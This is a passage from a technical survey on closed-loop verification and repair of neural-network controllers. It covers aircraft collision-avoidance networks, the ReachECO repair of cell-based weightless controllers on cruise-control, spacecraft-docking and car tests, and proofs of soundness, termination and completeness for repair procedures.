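
Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call properties of this kind "only sanity checks". These checks can reveal that a network has learned something unreasonable, but passing them does not show that the aircraft will stay apart.

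To prove that the aircraft is safe, an analysis needs a model of how both aircraft move, including any manoeuvres by the intruder, and of how quickly and accurately the pilot or autopilot follows the advice. Each advisory affects the next because it changes the aircraft's position and determines which network the system uses a second later. The proof must therefore follow the sequence of advisories through every encounter the system is meant to handle.

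### Closed-loop checks of collision-avoidance networks

Closed-loop checks of such networks predate Yang and colleagues' repair work. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) lists four earlier studies that applied reachability analysis to these networks.

Julian and Kochenderfer examined HorizontalCAS and a related system, VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a network verifier to find every advisory that could occur in each cell. They then computed which cells the aircraft could enter one second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing, so that a proof would cover all later steps.

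VerticalCAS passed for an intruder in level flight. It still passed when the ownship's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not when it differed by 6. It failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. The network might advise a descent while the pilot was still following earlier advice to climb, then reverse its advice once the aircraft had passed the intruder's altitude. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that prevents a second reversal, and the system passed again.

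HorizontalCAS passed verification with fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but verification failed once the turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the penalty for issuing alerts, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. The new networks passed with turn rates that varied by 0.2 degrees per second, but they issued alerts more often.

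This comes closer to closed-loop repair than correcting the ACAS Xu properties does. Both changes were made after a check of the moving aircraft failed, and the same kind of check then confirmed that they worked. However, people worked out the corrections, and the second one replaced the networks instead of adjusting them. HorizontalCAS still could not pass when the two aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the position measurements could be wrong by 5 per cent of the distance to the intruder.

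Clavière and colleagues object that Julian and Kochenderfer check for collisions only at separate moments, and their own method also covers the time in between. They applied it to an ACAS Xu controller with both aircraft at the same altitude and flying at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second. The intruder appeared 8,000 feet away, and the analysis covered the next 20 seconds. In 12 days of computation, they proved the system safe for 90.3 per cent of the initial states. The unproved states may lead to real collisions or may be false alarms. Proofs were hardest to obtain when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, and Clavière and colleagues suggest drawing new training examples from these cases.

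### Collisions in the original ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a much broader proof for the original 45 networks. They allowed the ownship to fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder to fly at up to 1,200. Their other assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the ownship followed each advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight.

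Bak and Tran's method rounds the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before they enter the network. The verifier can then run the network on every possible rounded input instead of bounding its outputs. It starts from the near collisions and works backwards one second at a time, keeping only states from which the networks would issue the required advisory. If it reaches a valid starting state, they simulate the encounter again without rounding.

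The method usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one failure, the intruder approached from behind while the ownship was already moving out of its path. The system's advice to turn brought the ownship back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the intruder's direction crossed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause.

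Simulation found such cases much less efficiently. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 near collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07.

Bak and Tran did not test repaired networks, but judging by Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures, many of these failures would probably remain after a repair. One near collision developed over 159 seconds, with a new advisory every second. If a repair changes 0.17 per cent of advisories at random, there is about a three-in-four chance that it leaves all 159 unchanged. This is a rough estimate, because the states in one encounter are not a random sample. Still, a repair designed to preserve the network's behaviour will also preserve dangerous behaviour, unless that behaviour violates a property the repair enforces.

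Bak and Tran also proved the system with rounded inputs safe, but only for ownship speeds of at least 1,000 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, but an engineer could build the rounding into the aircraft's software. The proof also checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so the proof could miss a near collision. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

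### When repairing the outputs is enough

Requiring the network to reproduce the original table is stricter than requiring it to satisfy ten properties. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, meet the stricter requirement by storing a correction for every grid point where a network disagrees with the table. Their networks needed no correction at 99.65 per cent of points for a horizontal system and 97.77 per cent for a vertical one. With the corrections, the output matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is.

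This guarantee does not cover states between the grid points. The network is also only as safe as the table, and Teuber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. Christensen and colleagues' horizontal system has 53,792 grid points for each network, and they estimate that the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion for each comparable part.

Repairing a network's outputs amounts to closed-loop repair if the properties ensure that every permitted advisory leads to a state with another permitted advisory. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) calls this condition "safeability", a term from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues. It is the same idea as a controlled invariant set. Its method builds the condition into the network's structure. The network issued no forbidden advisories in either of the two reported tests,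 and its accuracy was about 97 per cent in one and 95 per cent in the other.

Teuber and colleagues' output checks for vertical collision avoidance also come from a control envelope with its own safety proof. The ten ACAS Xu properties have no such proof. They cover separate boxes of inputs, and satisfying them at one moment does not ensure that a safe advisory will exist a second later.

Yang and colleagues' method could in principle repair a network until it satisfies a control envelope, but this would be much harder than the repairs they tested. Their forbidden sets have flat boundaries and concern only the outputs, whereas the envelope's limits are curved and depend on the aircraft's state. The check would also have to cover the whole range of encounters instead of a few boxes, and in their tests larger boxes increased the repair time from about a minute to as much as two hours. The repair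 might have to correct tens of thousands of unsafe regions, as it would in two of the vertical networks that Teuber and colleagues checked.

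## How can a failed multi-step check be turned into exact changes of action?

ReachECO, a repair procedure by Kresse and colleagues, starts from a failed reachability check and searches backwards for actions that would have avoided the failure. It changes the controller's output only where these actions are needed. The name comes from chip design, where an engineering change order (ECO) is a small correction to a finished circuit.

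### Controllers with one action per cell

ReachECO can edit actions exactly because its controllers output a single action for each box-shaped cell of the state space. This also makes the controllers easier to verify, because the verifier can run the network once per cell to get the exact action instead of bounding the network's output over a range of states.

In the earlier example with the plant $x'=x+u$, plain interval arithmetic raised a false alarm for the controller that outputs $-0.5x$. Suppose instead that the controller divides $[-1,1]$ into four cells, each 0.5 wide, and outputs −0.5 times the centre of the cell containing $x$. In the cell from 0.5 to 1, the action is −0.375, so the next state lies between 0.125 and 0.625. In the cell from 0 to 0.5, the action is −0.125, so the next state lies between −0.125 and 0.375. The other two cells mirror these, so the next state from any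 cell lies in $[-0.625,0.625]$. This interval is inside the starting interval $[-1,1]$, so one step of plain interval arithmetic is enough to certify the closed loop for all time.

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) builds such controllers by adding a layer in front of an ordinary network. The layer replaces each state variable with the two ends of the interval that contains it. With intervals 0.1 wide, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3), and so does every other state in the same cell. The network trains with this layer in place, and in tests it earned about as much reward as a network without the layer.

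Their verifier, BBReach, repeats three operations at every control step:

1. It cuts each reachable box along the cell borders.
2. It runs the network once for each piece and uses the plant model to bound where that action takes the piece.
3. It merges neighbouring boxes if a single box can cover them without adding much.

Without merging, the number of boxes grew rapidly. BBReach doesn't analyze the network's internals, so the network's size hardly affects the running time. On a cruise-control task with six state variables, it took about 15 seconds for a network with 60 neurons and for one with 400. Two verifiers that bound the network's output slowed with the larger network, Polar from 84 to 677 seconds and Verisig 2.0 from 113 to 2,617 seconds.

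Tian and colleagues trained 28 controllers for seven tasks, and BBReach verified all of them. On ordinary networks trained for the same tasks, Polar verified 24 and Verisig 2.0 verified 11, although Verisig does not support the ReLU networks that made up half of the test. Because the controllers differed as well as the verifiers, the results show the benefit of changing both together.

According to Kresse and colleagues, the earlier tool Trainify refines the cells and continues training until the controller meets its requirements. ReachECO keeps the cells fixed and changes only their actions.

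### Weightless controllers

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, introduced the type of controller that ReachECO repairs in its tests. They designed it for small, low-power chips, and it calculates an action without multiplying by any weights:

1. It compares each measurement with a list of thresholds and records a 1 for each threshold the measurement reaches. With thresholds at 0, 10 and 20 metres, a distance of 14 metres becomes 1, 1, 0.
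2. It passes these bits through two layers of lookup tables. Each table reads six bits and returns one, so it has to store 64 answers.
3. For each action variable, such as braking or steering, it counts the ones in a group of final outputs and converts the count into an action.

States between the same thresholds produce the same bits and therefore the same action, so the thresholds define the cells. Lookup tables have no ordinary gradients, but an approximation lets standard reinforcement learning algorithms train them.

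On four of five simulated locomotion tasks, these controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary networks. On the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, they scored 7,500, compared with 11,500 for an ordinary network. A version with 16 times as many tables per layer and finer thresholds reached 10,300. Kresse and Lampert list the large amount of computation needed for training as a limitation. They measured performance but did not attempt closed-loop verification, which would be far harder on some of these tasks. One robot has 376 inputs, and dividing each into about 60 intervals gives more than 10^600 cells.

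### From a failed step to a safe action

Let $L$ be the part of the losing set that ReachECO knows so far, at first perhaps only the unsafe set $U$. An action $a$ counts as safe for one step from a box $B$ if

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Tube}}(B,a)\cap U=\emptyset\quad\text{and}\quad\widehat{\mathrm{Post}}(B,a)\cap L=\emptyset ,$$

where the hats mark over-approximations. The repair then works as follows:

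1. **Propagate.** ReachECO computes the reachable boxes one step at a time, much as BBReach does.
2. **Collect failures.** It lists every box in which the controller's present action is not safe for one step.
3. **Search.** For each of these boxes, it looks for another action that is safe.
4. **Step back.** If it finds none, it goes back to the box that led to this one and searches there, looking one step further ahead.
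5. **Record losing regions.** If every available action takes a whole box into the known losing set, ReachECO adds the box to that set.
6. **Choose jointly.** Once every failure has a solution, it looks for one action per cell that satisfies all of them.
7. **Verify again.** It resumes the reachability computation from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

A search over two steps has to establish that

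$$\exists a_0:\ \mathrm{safe}(B_0,a_0)\ \text{ and, for every successor box } B_1,\ \exists a_1:\ \mathrm{safe}(B_1,a_1).$$

One action can take a box into several cells, and $a_0$ fails if any resulting piece has no safe next action. Longer searches repeat this check at each further step.

When ReachECO finds no safe action for a box, it steps back but does not add the box to the losing set. Some states in the box might still be safe, because a successor may touch the losing set only at one corner.

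In the earlier example, a car starts 45 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, coasts for one control period and then brakes fully. The check fails in the seventh period, when braking can no longer prevent the crash. ReachECO steps back six times to the first period, where it looks for an action that keeps the car safe for seven periods. Full braking does this, but so does braking at 2 m/s², which only delays the crash until the eighth period. If both are available, ReachECO may choose the weaker braking because it is closer to coasting. The forward check then fails at the next step, and the repair continues. With the complete losing set, ReachECO would have rejected the weaker braking immediately, because it leaves the car 35.25 metres from the wall when it needs 36.1 metres to stop.

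ReachECO also removes some false alarms before it starts a search. To save time, it merges all the boxes in a cell into one, which can add states that the closed loop never reaches. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the last step without merging. If the failure disappears, it makes no repair and stops merging in that cell at that step. ReachECO divides each control interval into ten parts to check for violations between updates, and rechecks any apparent violation using 100 parts.

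### When two failures need different actions in the same cell

Separate searches can produce solutions that no single controller can carry out. Suppose a robot moves forward one metre per step and can also move one metre left or right during that step. A thin barrier two metres ahead extends 1.2 metres to either side of a centre line. The robot starts between 1.5 and 1.9 metres from the line, on either side. The space is divided into cells one metre long and two metres wide, with the middle ones centred on the line.

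The original controller steers towards the centre in both outer cells. One metre from the barrier, the robot is in the middle cell, 0.5 to 0.9 metres to the left or right of the line. There the controller steers straight ahead, and the robot hits the barrier. The robot can avoid the barrier only by steering left if it is on the left of the line, or right if it is on the right. Both positions belong to the same cell, which can have only one action.

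ReachECO therefore takes the conflicting boxes back to the start, where they are in different cells, and searches two steps ahead. If the outer cells nearer the barrier already send the robot straight ahead, three solutions change only two cells each:

| | Left cell at the start | Right cell at the start | Middle cell, one metre from the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | steer right | steer left | straight |
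| Solution 1 | straight | straight | straight |
| Solution 2 | steer right | straight | steer left |
| Solution 3 | straight | steer left | steer right |

In the second solution, a robot coming from the left still enters the middle cell and steers out, while a robot coming from the right never enters it. ReachECO can find such combinations because it stores every safe continuation from a search, not just the first.

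To choose among them, ReachECO gives a constraint solver a yes-or-no variable for each possible action in each cell. Exactly one action per cell must be "yes", and every box the chosen actions lead to must also have a safe action. The solver has up to 60 seconds to look for the combination closest to the original controller.

Two searches that have both reached the initial set cannot go back any further, so ReachECO returns "unknown" if their requirements still conflict. If a new requirement from the initial set conflicts with an older one from a later step, ReachECO can drop the older one. The next forward check will show whether this has brought back the old failure.

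After certification, ReachECO keeps only the edits in cells that the repaired closed loop can visit. The final controller is

$$\pi'(x)=\pi_0(x)+\sum_{q}g_q(x)\,\Delta_q ,$$

where the sum runs over the edited cells, $g_q(x)$ is 1 inside cell $q$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\Delta_q$ is the correction. In a weightless controller, the threshold bits already show which cell the state is in. If the state is between 10 and 20 metres, the bit for 10 is 1 and the bit for 20 is 0. A small extra circuit reads these bits, looks up the correction and adds it to the count of ones, and it does so without delaying the action.

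### Cruise control

The cruise-control test uses the car-following model from Teuber and colleagues. The maximum deceleration of 100 m/s² is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the test does not model a car realistically. But it has an exact losing set, the states in which the distance is at most $v^2/200$ at closing speed $v$.

Kresse and colleagues trained five weightless controllers with PPO. The controllers caused collisions in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs. The initial set covered distances up to 100 metres and about 96 per cent of the states from which the approaching car could still avoid a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and certified them for unlimited time.

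When the losing set was known, ReachECO raised the mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Most of this gain probably came from preventing collisions, because each one lowers the reward by 2,000 points. The reward also typically varied by 1,900 to 2,800 points between runs of the same controller before repair, and by about 40 afterwards.

Kresse and colleagues used a smaller initial set, with distances up to 30 metres, to measure how much knowing the losing set helps. ReachECO could choose from 11 accelerations, except where the table lists a different number.

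| What ReachECO knew or recorded | Mean time for repair and verification |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe set, with no losing regions recorded | 163 s |
| Losing regions recorded during the repair | 29 s |
| Part of the losing set computed beforehand | 11 s |
| Losing regions recorded during the repair, full braking as the only new action | 5 s |
| The exact losing set | 3 s |

If the exact losing set is known, searches never have to look more than one step ahead. Recording losing regions still saves a lot of time when the exact set isn't known, because later searches can stop when they reach one.

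For distances up to 100 metres, some searches without the exact losing set had to look at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions at each step, that could mean checking 285 billion sequences, which made the full search infeasible. ReachECO could finish in 19 seconds if full braking was the only new action it considered. This restriction relies on knowing that full braking is always the safest response to a car ahead, and many other plants have no single action that is safest everywhere.

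Giving ReachECO the exact losing set also led to smaller repairs. At 100 metres, it changed an average of 91 of roughly 6,700 cells with the set and 153 without it. Most of the changes were close to the boundary of the losing set, even when ReachECO was not given the set.

### Other ways to repair the cruise controller

Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with four other repairs on the larger initial set. Two of the four used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the controller on examples of the desired action. In states where the verifier found a failure, the desired action was full braking. To limit unnecessary changes, the training data also included 100,000 safe examples with the original actions. The table gives the mean change on a scale where full braking is 1.

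| Method | Controller | Given the losing set | Certified | Time | States with a changed action | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | weightless | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning on BBReach failures | weightless | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning on NCubeV failures | ReLU | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE on NCubeV failures | ReLU | yes | no | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
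| ReachECO, full braking only | weightless | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym | ReLU | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because both methods repaired weightless controllers and were given the losing set. Both produced certified controllers, but fine-tuning changed almost every action, by about a third of full braking on average. A different training recipe might have preserved more of the original actions. However, the controller uses the same lookup tables in many cells, so fine-tuning cannot confine a change to one cell the way ReachECO does.

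*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) introduced REASSURE, a repair method for ReLU networks. In a linear region that violates a requirement, REASSURE finds the smallest linear correction that removes the violation, then adds a small patch network that applies the correction inside that region.

In one REASSURE example, a network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must stay between 0 and 2, but the output is 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9). REASSURE subtracts half of each input throughout the faulty region, which reduces the output at that point to 1.7. The correction has to fade out over a narrow band around the region because a ReLU network's output cannot jump. ReachECO's corrections can stop exactly at cell borders, where a weightless controller's output already jumps.

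Fu and Li guarantee that REASSURE corrects the network's output in the faulty region, but not that the closed loop is safe. In the cruise-control test, NCubeV found the regions where the network violated the control envelope, and REASSURE changed the output there to full braking. The patched network may therefore be safe, but Kresse and colleagues could not certify it because NCubeV does not support its structure.

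Another reason the changes are small is that the original network needed less repair. It caused collisions in 12.7 per cent of simulations, while the weightless controllers averaged about 25 per cent. Kresse and colleagues report REASSURE's result for only this network. In another comparison, using controllers for assistive devices, *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) found that REASSURE's patches considerably worsened performance inside the repaired regions.

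Kresse and colleagues used the losing set's boundary to place a tenth of the training starts just inside the safe region, but they did not include the set in the requirement they gave STLGym. They fine-tuned a controller in five runs and tested it at ten points in each run. Every version had collisions when it started close to the boundary, so they did not try to certify any of them. In some runs, the reward also fell substantially.

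### Docking a spacecraft

The docking test has four state variables, the spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane. The controller sets the thrust once a second. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre from the dock. The spacecraft starts 70 to 120 metres from the dock along each axis, and its highest starting speeds are within 2 per cent of the limit.

Kresse and colleagues trained three weightless controllers and certified all of them up to docking, which required more than 850 steps, or over 14 minutes of flight. The ARCH competition requires only 40 steps, and no tool there has verified the full initial set. But Kresse and colleagues did not certify the particular ordinary neural network that the competition uses as its controller. Their result shows that a different type of controller can be certified for the same task, even from a larger initial set.

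| | Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Controller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe simulations before repair | 100% | 100% | 75.9% |
| Cells changed | 5 | 0 | 3,309 |
| Time for repair and verification | 15 min | 23 min | 65 min |
| Mean reward before repair | 3.07 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Mean reward after repair | 3.07 | 2.99 | 3.06 |

Controller 2 passed without any changes, so its certificate is evidence for the verifier and the type of controller, not for the repair. The controller violated the speed limit in 4.4 per cent of simulations that started on a circle 130 metres from the dock. The certificate does not apply to those starts because they are outside the initial set.

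Only the third controller had failures in simulations from the initial set. ReachECO changed about one in 200,000 of its 690 million cells. This fraction understates the repair because most of the cells are never used in a docking run, while most of the changed cells are close to the dock, where every successful run ends. The correction circuit also nearly doubled the size of the controller, from about 6,900 lookup tables to 13,300.

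A simpler method without reachability analysis would have needed many more lookup tables, because it would have corrected every safe cell from which the controller could break the speed limit, whether or not the spacecraft could reach that cell. Kresse and colleagues estimated that it would have taken at least 120,000 additional lookup tables for the third controller and 87,000 for the second, which needed no correction.

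ReachECO had help finding safe actions here too, from a backup controller. This controller proposed an action that would take the spacecraft towards the dock at 0.15 m/s, which is below the speed limit at any distance. Twenty-one searches still had to look two steps ahead because the spacecraft could break the limit between two control updates.

### The car: rare dangers or false alarms?

In the third test, a car with four state variables must steer around two obstacles. It starts anywhere in a square one metre wide, with small variations in heading and speed. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulations, but its reachability check failed at step three. ReachECO could change only the steering, choosing from six corrections of different sizes and the two extreme positions. It changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells and certified the car after 42 seconds. Seven of its searches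 had to look three steps ahead.

The simulations do not rule out real failures. If 0.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision, a set of 1,000 simulations would include no collisions about one time in 20. The simulated cars almost never entered some of the cells that ReachECO changed, which is consistent with either a rare danger or a false alarm.

The verifier may raise false alarms because it encloses the turning car's reachable states in axis-aligned boxes at every step, and these boxes can include states the car cannot reach. ReachECO's finer check between updates mainly reduces the margin for movement between check times, to about two centimetres. It does not remove the error from the boxes.

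More targeted tests could have settled some of these cases. ReachECO can trace each failure back to the part of the initial set where it began. Simulations started there would be more likely to find a real collision than simulations started from the whole square. Another option is to split this part into smaller boxes and check each one separately, as König and colleagues did for the cart-pole. Kresse and colleagues do not report either test.

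The same question applies to the five cells that ReachECO changed in the first docking controller, which also had no failures in simulation. Simulations had already shown that the danger was real for the five cruise controllers and the third docking controller.

If the car's alarms were false, the changes made it possible to certify the car but did not make it safer. They probably did little harm, because the simulated cars rarely entered some of the changed cells. But Kresse and colleagues do not report the car's reward after repair, so the effect on performance is unknown.

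### Limits of the method

The largest systems in these tests have four state variables, and each added variable multiplies the number of cells. Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more variables the most important remaining challenge, both for verification and for the search for safe actions.

Long searches are the main computational burden on systems where mistakes have delayed consequences. The cruise-control and docking tests avoided much of this searching because someone already knew a good safe action. A short list of actions keeps the search manageable, but ReachECO may then record a region as losing even though an action outside the list could still save the system.

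Kresse and colleagues also wrote separate formulas for each plant to calculate where a box goes during a control interval. They run quickly on a graphics processor but are fairly loose. Tighter general-purpose methods could reduce false alarms and make ReachECO easier to apply to new plants.

ReachECO does not split cells, so their size limits which repairs are possible. In the barrier example, dividing the middle cell along the centre line would have let the controller steer left on one side and right on the other, without changing any earlier action. If two starting positions in the same cell need different actions, stepping back cannot help, and the repair fails unless the engineer trains a controller with finer cells.

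The restriction to cell-based controllers matters most in practice, because anyone with an ordinary neural controller would first have to train a cell-based replacement. ReachECO could then preserve most of the replacement's behaviour, but the replacement might already behave differently from the original controller.

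## Does the repair process end, and what does its certificate guarantee?

Kresse and colleagues prove guarantees for ReachECO that most other repair methods lack. Four properties are involved, and a procedure can have some of them without the others:

- Soundness: every controller that the procedure certifies is safe in the model.
- Termination: the procedure always stops, with or without a repair.
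- Completeness: if a repair exists, the procedure finds one.
- Preservation: behaviour that was safe before the repair stays safe.

A procedure that gave up immediately would be sound, would terminate and would preserve everything, but it would never repair a controller.

### Soundness comes from the last check

The proof of soundness does not depend on how the controller is changed. ISAR searches at random, but any region that passes its final verification is proven safe. Even a carefully targeted change gives no guarantee about the closed loop until a verifier has checked the result.

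After each change, ReachECO resumes its check at the earliest step the change could affect and keeps the sets from earlier steps. The soundness proof by Kresse and colleagues therefore requires every set in the final computation to be valid for the final controller. In the docking test, they saved time by resuming later than this rule allows, so some of the kept sets could have been out of date. This shortcut could not lead to a false certificate because they issued the certificate only after a complete pass over the initial set that needed no further repair.

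### When removing counterexamples can go on for ever

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) analyses a simple repair loop for static networks. A verifier finds a counterexample, which is an input at which the network violates a requirement. The repair step then looks for the best parameters that satisfy the requirement at every counterexample found so far, and the verifier checks the network again.

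If this loop ends, its result is optimal. The final parameters satisfy the requirement everywhere, and they were already the best choice when only the known counterexamples counted. But the loop may not end, even with a single parameter. Suppose the network outputs $\theta-x$, which must not be negative for any $x$ in $[0,1]$, and the repair should keep $|\theta|$ as small as possible. The correct answer is $\theta=1$. Starting from $\theta=0$, let the verifier return

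$$x_N=\frac12-\frac{1}{N+2}$$

in round $N$. The counterexamples are 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each is a real violation, and the repair removes it by raising $\theta$ to the same value. But $\theta$ only approaches 1/2, so the loop never ends. A verifier that returned the worst violation, $x=1$, would have led to the answer in one round.

The repair loop may never end if the inputs are unbounded, even when every round uses one of the worst counterexamples. In another construction by Boetius and colleagues, a network has the two outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\theta)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta-x)$. Their sum must be at least 1 for every real number $x$, and the first output should be as small as possible. The solution is $\theta=-1$. If the loop starts at $\theta=1$, one of the worst counterexamples is $x=1$, and raising $\theta$ to 2 removes it while keeping the first output at its minimum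 of 0. Then $x=2$ is a counterexample, $\theta$ rises to 3, and every later round moves $\theta$ further from the solution.

The repair loop must end if the requirement depends linearly on the input and the input set is a box or another bounded shape with flat faces. The worst violation is then always at a corner, there are finitely many corners, and a repaired corner cannot become a counterexample again. The same argument works for a single ReLU neuron on a box if the verifier returns corners. In a network with several layers, the worst input can be anywhere in the box and can move after each repair. Boetius and colleagues leave open whether the loop always ends for such networks when the inputs are bounded and the verifier returns the worst violation.

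The repair process would have to end under two extra conditions. First, each repair must satisfy the requirement with a margin $\delta$ at every known counterexample. Second, limits on the weights must ensure that this margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Correcting one counterexample then also corrects every input within $\delta/L$ of it. New counterexamples must be further than that from all earlier ones, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many of them. With a margin of 0.01, the loop for $\theta-x$ ends after at most about 100 rounds. But with six inputs between 0 and 1 and a spacing of 0.01, there is room for about $10^{12}$ counterexamples, so this guarantee may be of little practical use.

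The repair loop did not run endlessly in any experiment, even when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample it found. Boetius and colleagues report that stopping there made repairs faster in 97 per cent of the ACAS Xu cases, although searching for the worst violation took fewer rounds in 79 per cent. The repairs used a small margin of $10^{-4}$, which may have helped the loop to end.

Closed-loop repair is also difficult because a changed controller may drive the system into states that were irrelevant before. Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove even the known counterexamples. VESPA therefore limits the number of rounds, so it always stops, but the final policy may still be unsafe.

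### Why ReachECO must end

ReachECO chooses from a finite number of controllers because there are finitely many cells and each has a finite list of actions. The test with the car and two obstacles had 40,000 cells with up to nine possible actions each, so the number of possible controllers has up to about 38,000 digits.

Each repair rules out the current controller. When a check fails, ReachECO finds a box $B$ from which the current controller fails the safety check for some number of steps $h$. It then adds a constraint that the next controller must be safe from $B$ for $h$ steps. The current controller violates this constraint, so the set of permitted controllers shrinks.

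ReachECO sometimes drops an old constraint that conflicts with a new one starting in the initial set, which could permit controllers it had already ruled out. But it never drops constraints that start in the initial set, and the new one excludes the present controller. The set of controllers permitted by these permanent constraints therefore shrinks each time, which can happen only finitely often. Between drops, every repair shrinks the full set of permitted controllers. The known losing set can also grow only finitely often.

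The proof assumes a finite horizon, a finite number of initial boxes and a constraint solver that finds a suitable combination of actions whenever one exists. Under these conditions, ReachECO ends with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown".

This argument does not work for a parameter that can take any real value. In the $\theta-x$ example, each round also rules out the current value of $\theta$, but infinitely many values remain.

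### What "complete" leaves out

Kresse and colleagues also prove completeness relative to the verifier's over-approximation. Suppose some controller with the same cells keeps every initial box safe for $T$ steps according to the verifier's computed sets. If ReachECO searches all actions exhaustively, it returns a certified controller, though not necessarily the same one. A weaker version of the theorem allows a shorter list of actions, as long as it includes the ones such a controller would take.

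The theorem does not cover safe controllers that the verifier cannot prove safe, or controllers that need smaller cells. It also excludes a controller that stays safe for $T$ steps but enters the known losing set on the way. An "unknown" answer therefore does not prove that no repair exists. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there can be too many actions to try. A stronger theorem about the true reachable sets over unlimited time is impossible for general systems because their safety is undecidable.

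### Why the smallest repair is hard to find

None of these theorems guarantees that the repaired controller is the one closest to the original. *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games* (Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli, 2023) shows that finding the closest repair can be hard even with finitely many states. In these games, two players move a token through a network, one trying to bring it to a target and the other trying to prevent this. A strategy specifies one move for each position where the first player has a choice. Finding a winning strategy takes polynomial time, but finding the one with the fewest changes from a given strategy is NP-complete.

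The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which can be pictured as selecting as few towns as possible so that every road between two towns has a selected town at one or both ends. In the corresponding game, the first player can move the token from any town straight to the target or let the opponent move it to a neighbouring town. The original strategy always lets the opponent move. If a repair leaves the strategy unchanged at two neighbouring towns, the opponent can move the token back and forth between them forever. The repair must therefore change the strategy at one or both ends of every road, so finding the smallest repair means solving the vertex cover problem.

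Gaillard and colleagues also give a faster method, which repeatedly makes the change that rescues the most positions. It does not always find the smallest repair, but it came close in their tests. In *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation*, Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues make the problem smaller by merging positions that the same change would rescue. This preserves an optimal solution, but the general problem remains NP-complete.

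These results are about reaching a target, and avoiding unsafe states can be easier. If the full losing set of a finite game is known and the strategy must be safe from every state outside it, the smallest repair changes exactly those moves that could lead into the losing set. Choosing which moves to change is harder when the strategy must be safe only from certain initial states, because one early change may make several later ones unnecessary.

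### How the main methods compare

| Method | Sound? | Always ends? | Complete? | Preserves safe behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VESPA | Yes, if the last check passes | Yes, it has a maximum number of rounds | No, training can miss a safe policy | Not guaranteed; it rejects policies with worse overall verification results |
| Wu and colleagues' reachability loss | Yes, for the neural plant model | Only with a limit on training | No, training can get stuck | Partly; separate copies leave the first controller intact |
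| Safe-by-Repair | Only for the corrected state's next step and the protected set | Yes, it solves two convex problems per counterexample | No, it considers only some of the possible changes | Yes, for the protected set over a few steps |
| Yang and colleagues' output repair | Yes, for the network's outputs but not the closed loop | Not proved, but the reported repairs ended | No, training can stall | Not guaranteed; an optional loss term encourages it |
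| ISAR | Yes, for regions that pass the last check | Yes, with a limit on each search | No, a random search can miss a repair | Not guaranteed; the search protects only samples |
| Yu and colleagues' monitoring | No, it checks only observed runs | Not proved | No, retraining can fail | Not guaranteed |
| ReachECO | Yes, the last check covers the initial set | Yes, there are finitely many controllers | Only for the given cells, searched actions and verifier | Yes from the initial set, up to the certified horizon |

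If the last check covers the whole initial set, every trajectory that starts there is safe up to the certified horizon, including those that were safe before the repair. The risk of making safe trajectories unsafe is therefore a separate concern mainly when the repair only partly succeeds or when the system may start outside the initial set. For example, a previously safe trajectory from outside the set could become unsafe if it passes through a cell that ReachECO has edited.

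### The limits of the certified problem

A certificate applies only to a particular initial set, horizon and plant model, and it depends on assumptions about what the controller can measure. Extending the initial set or horizon takes more computation and may cause new false alarms. The guarantee holds for unlimited time only if the analysis reaches an inductive fixed point.

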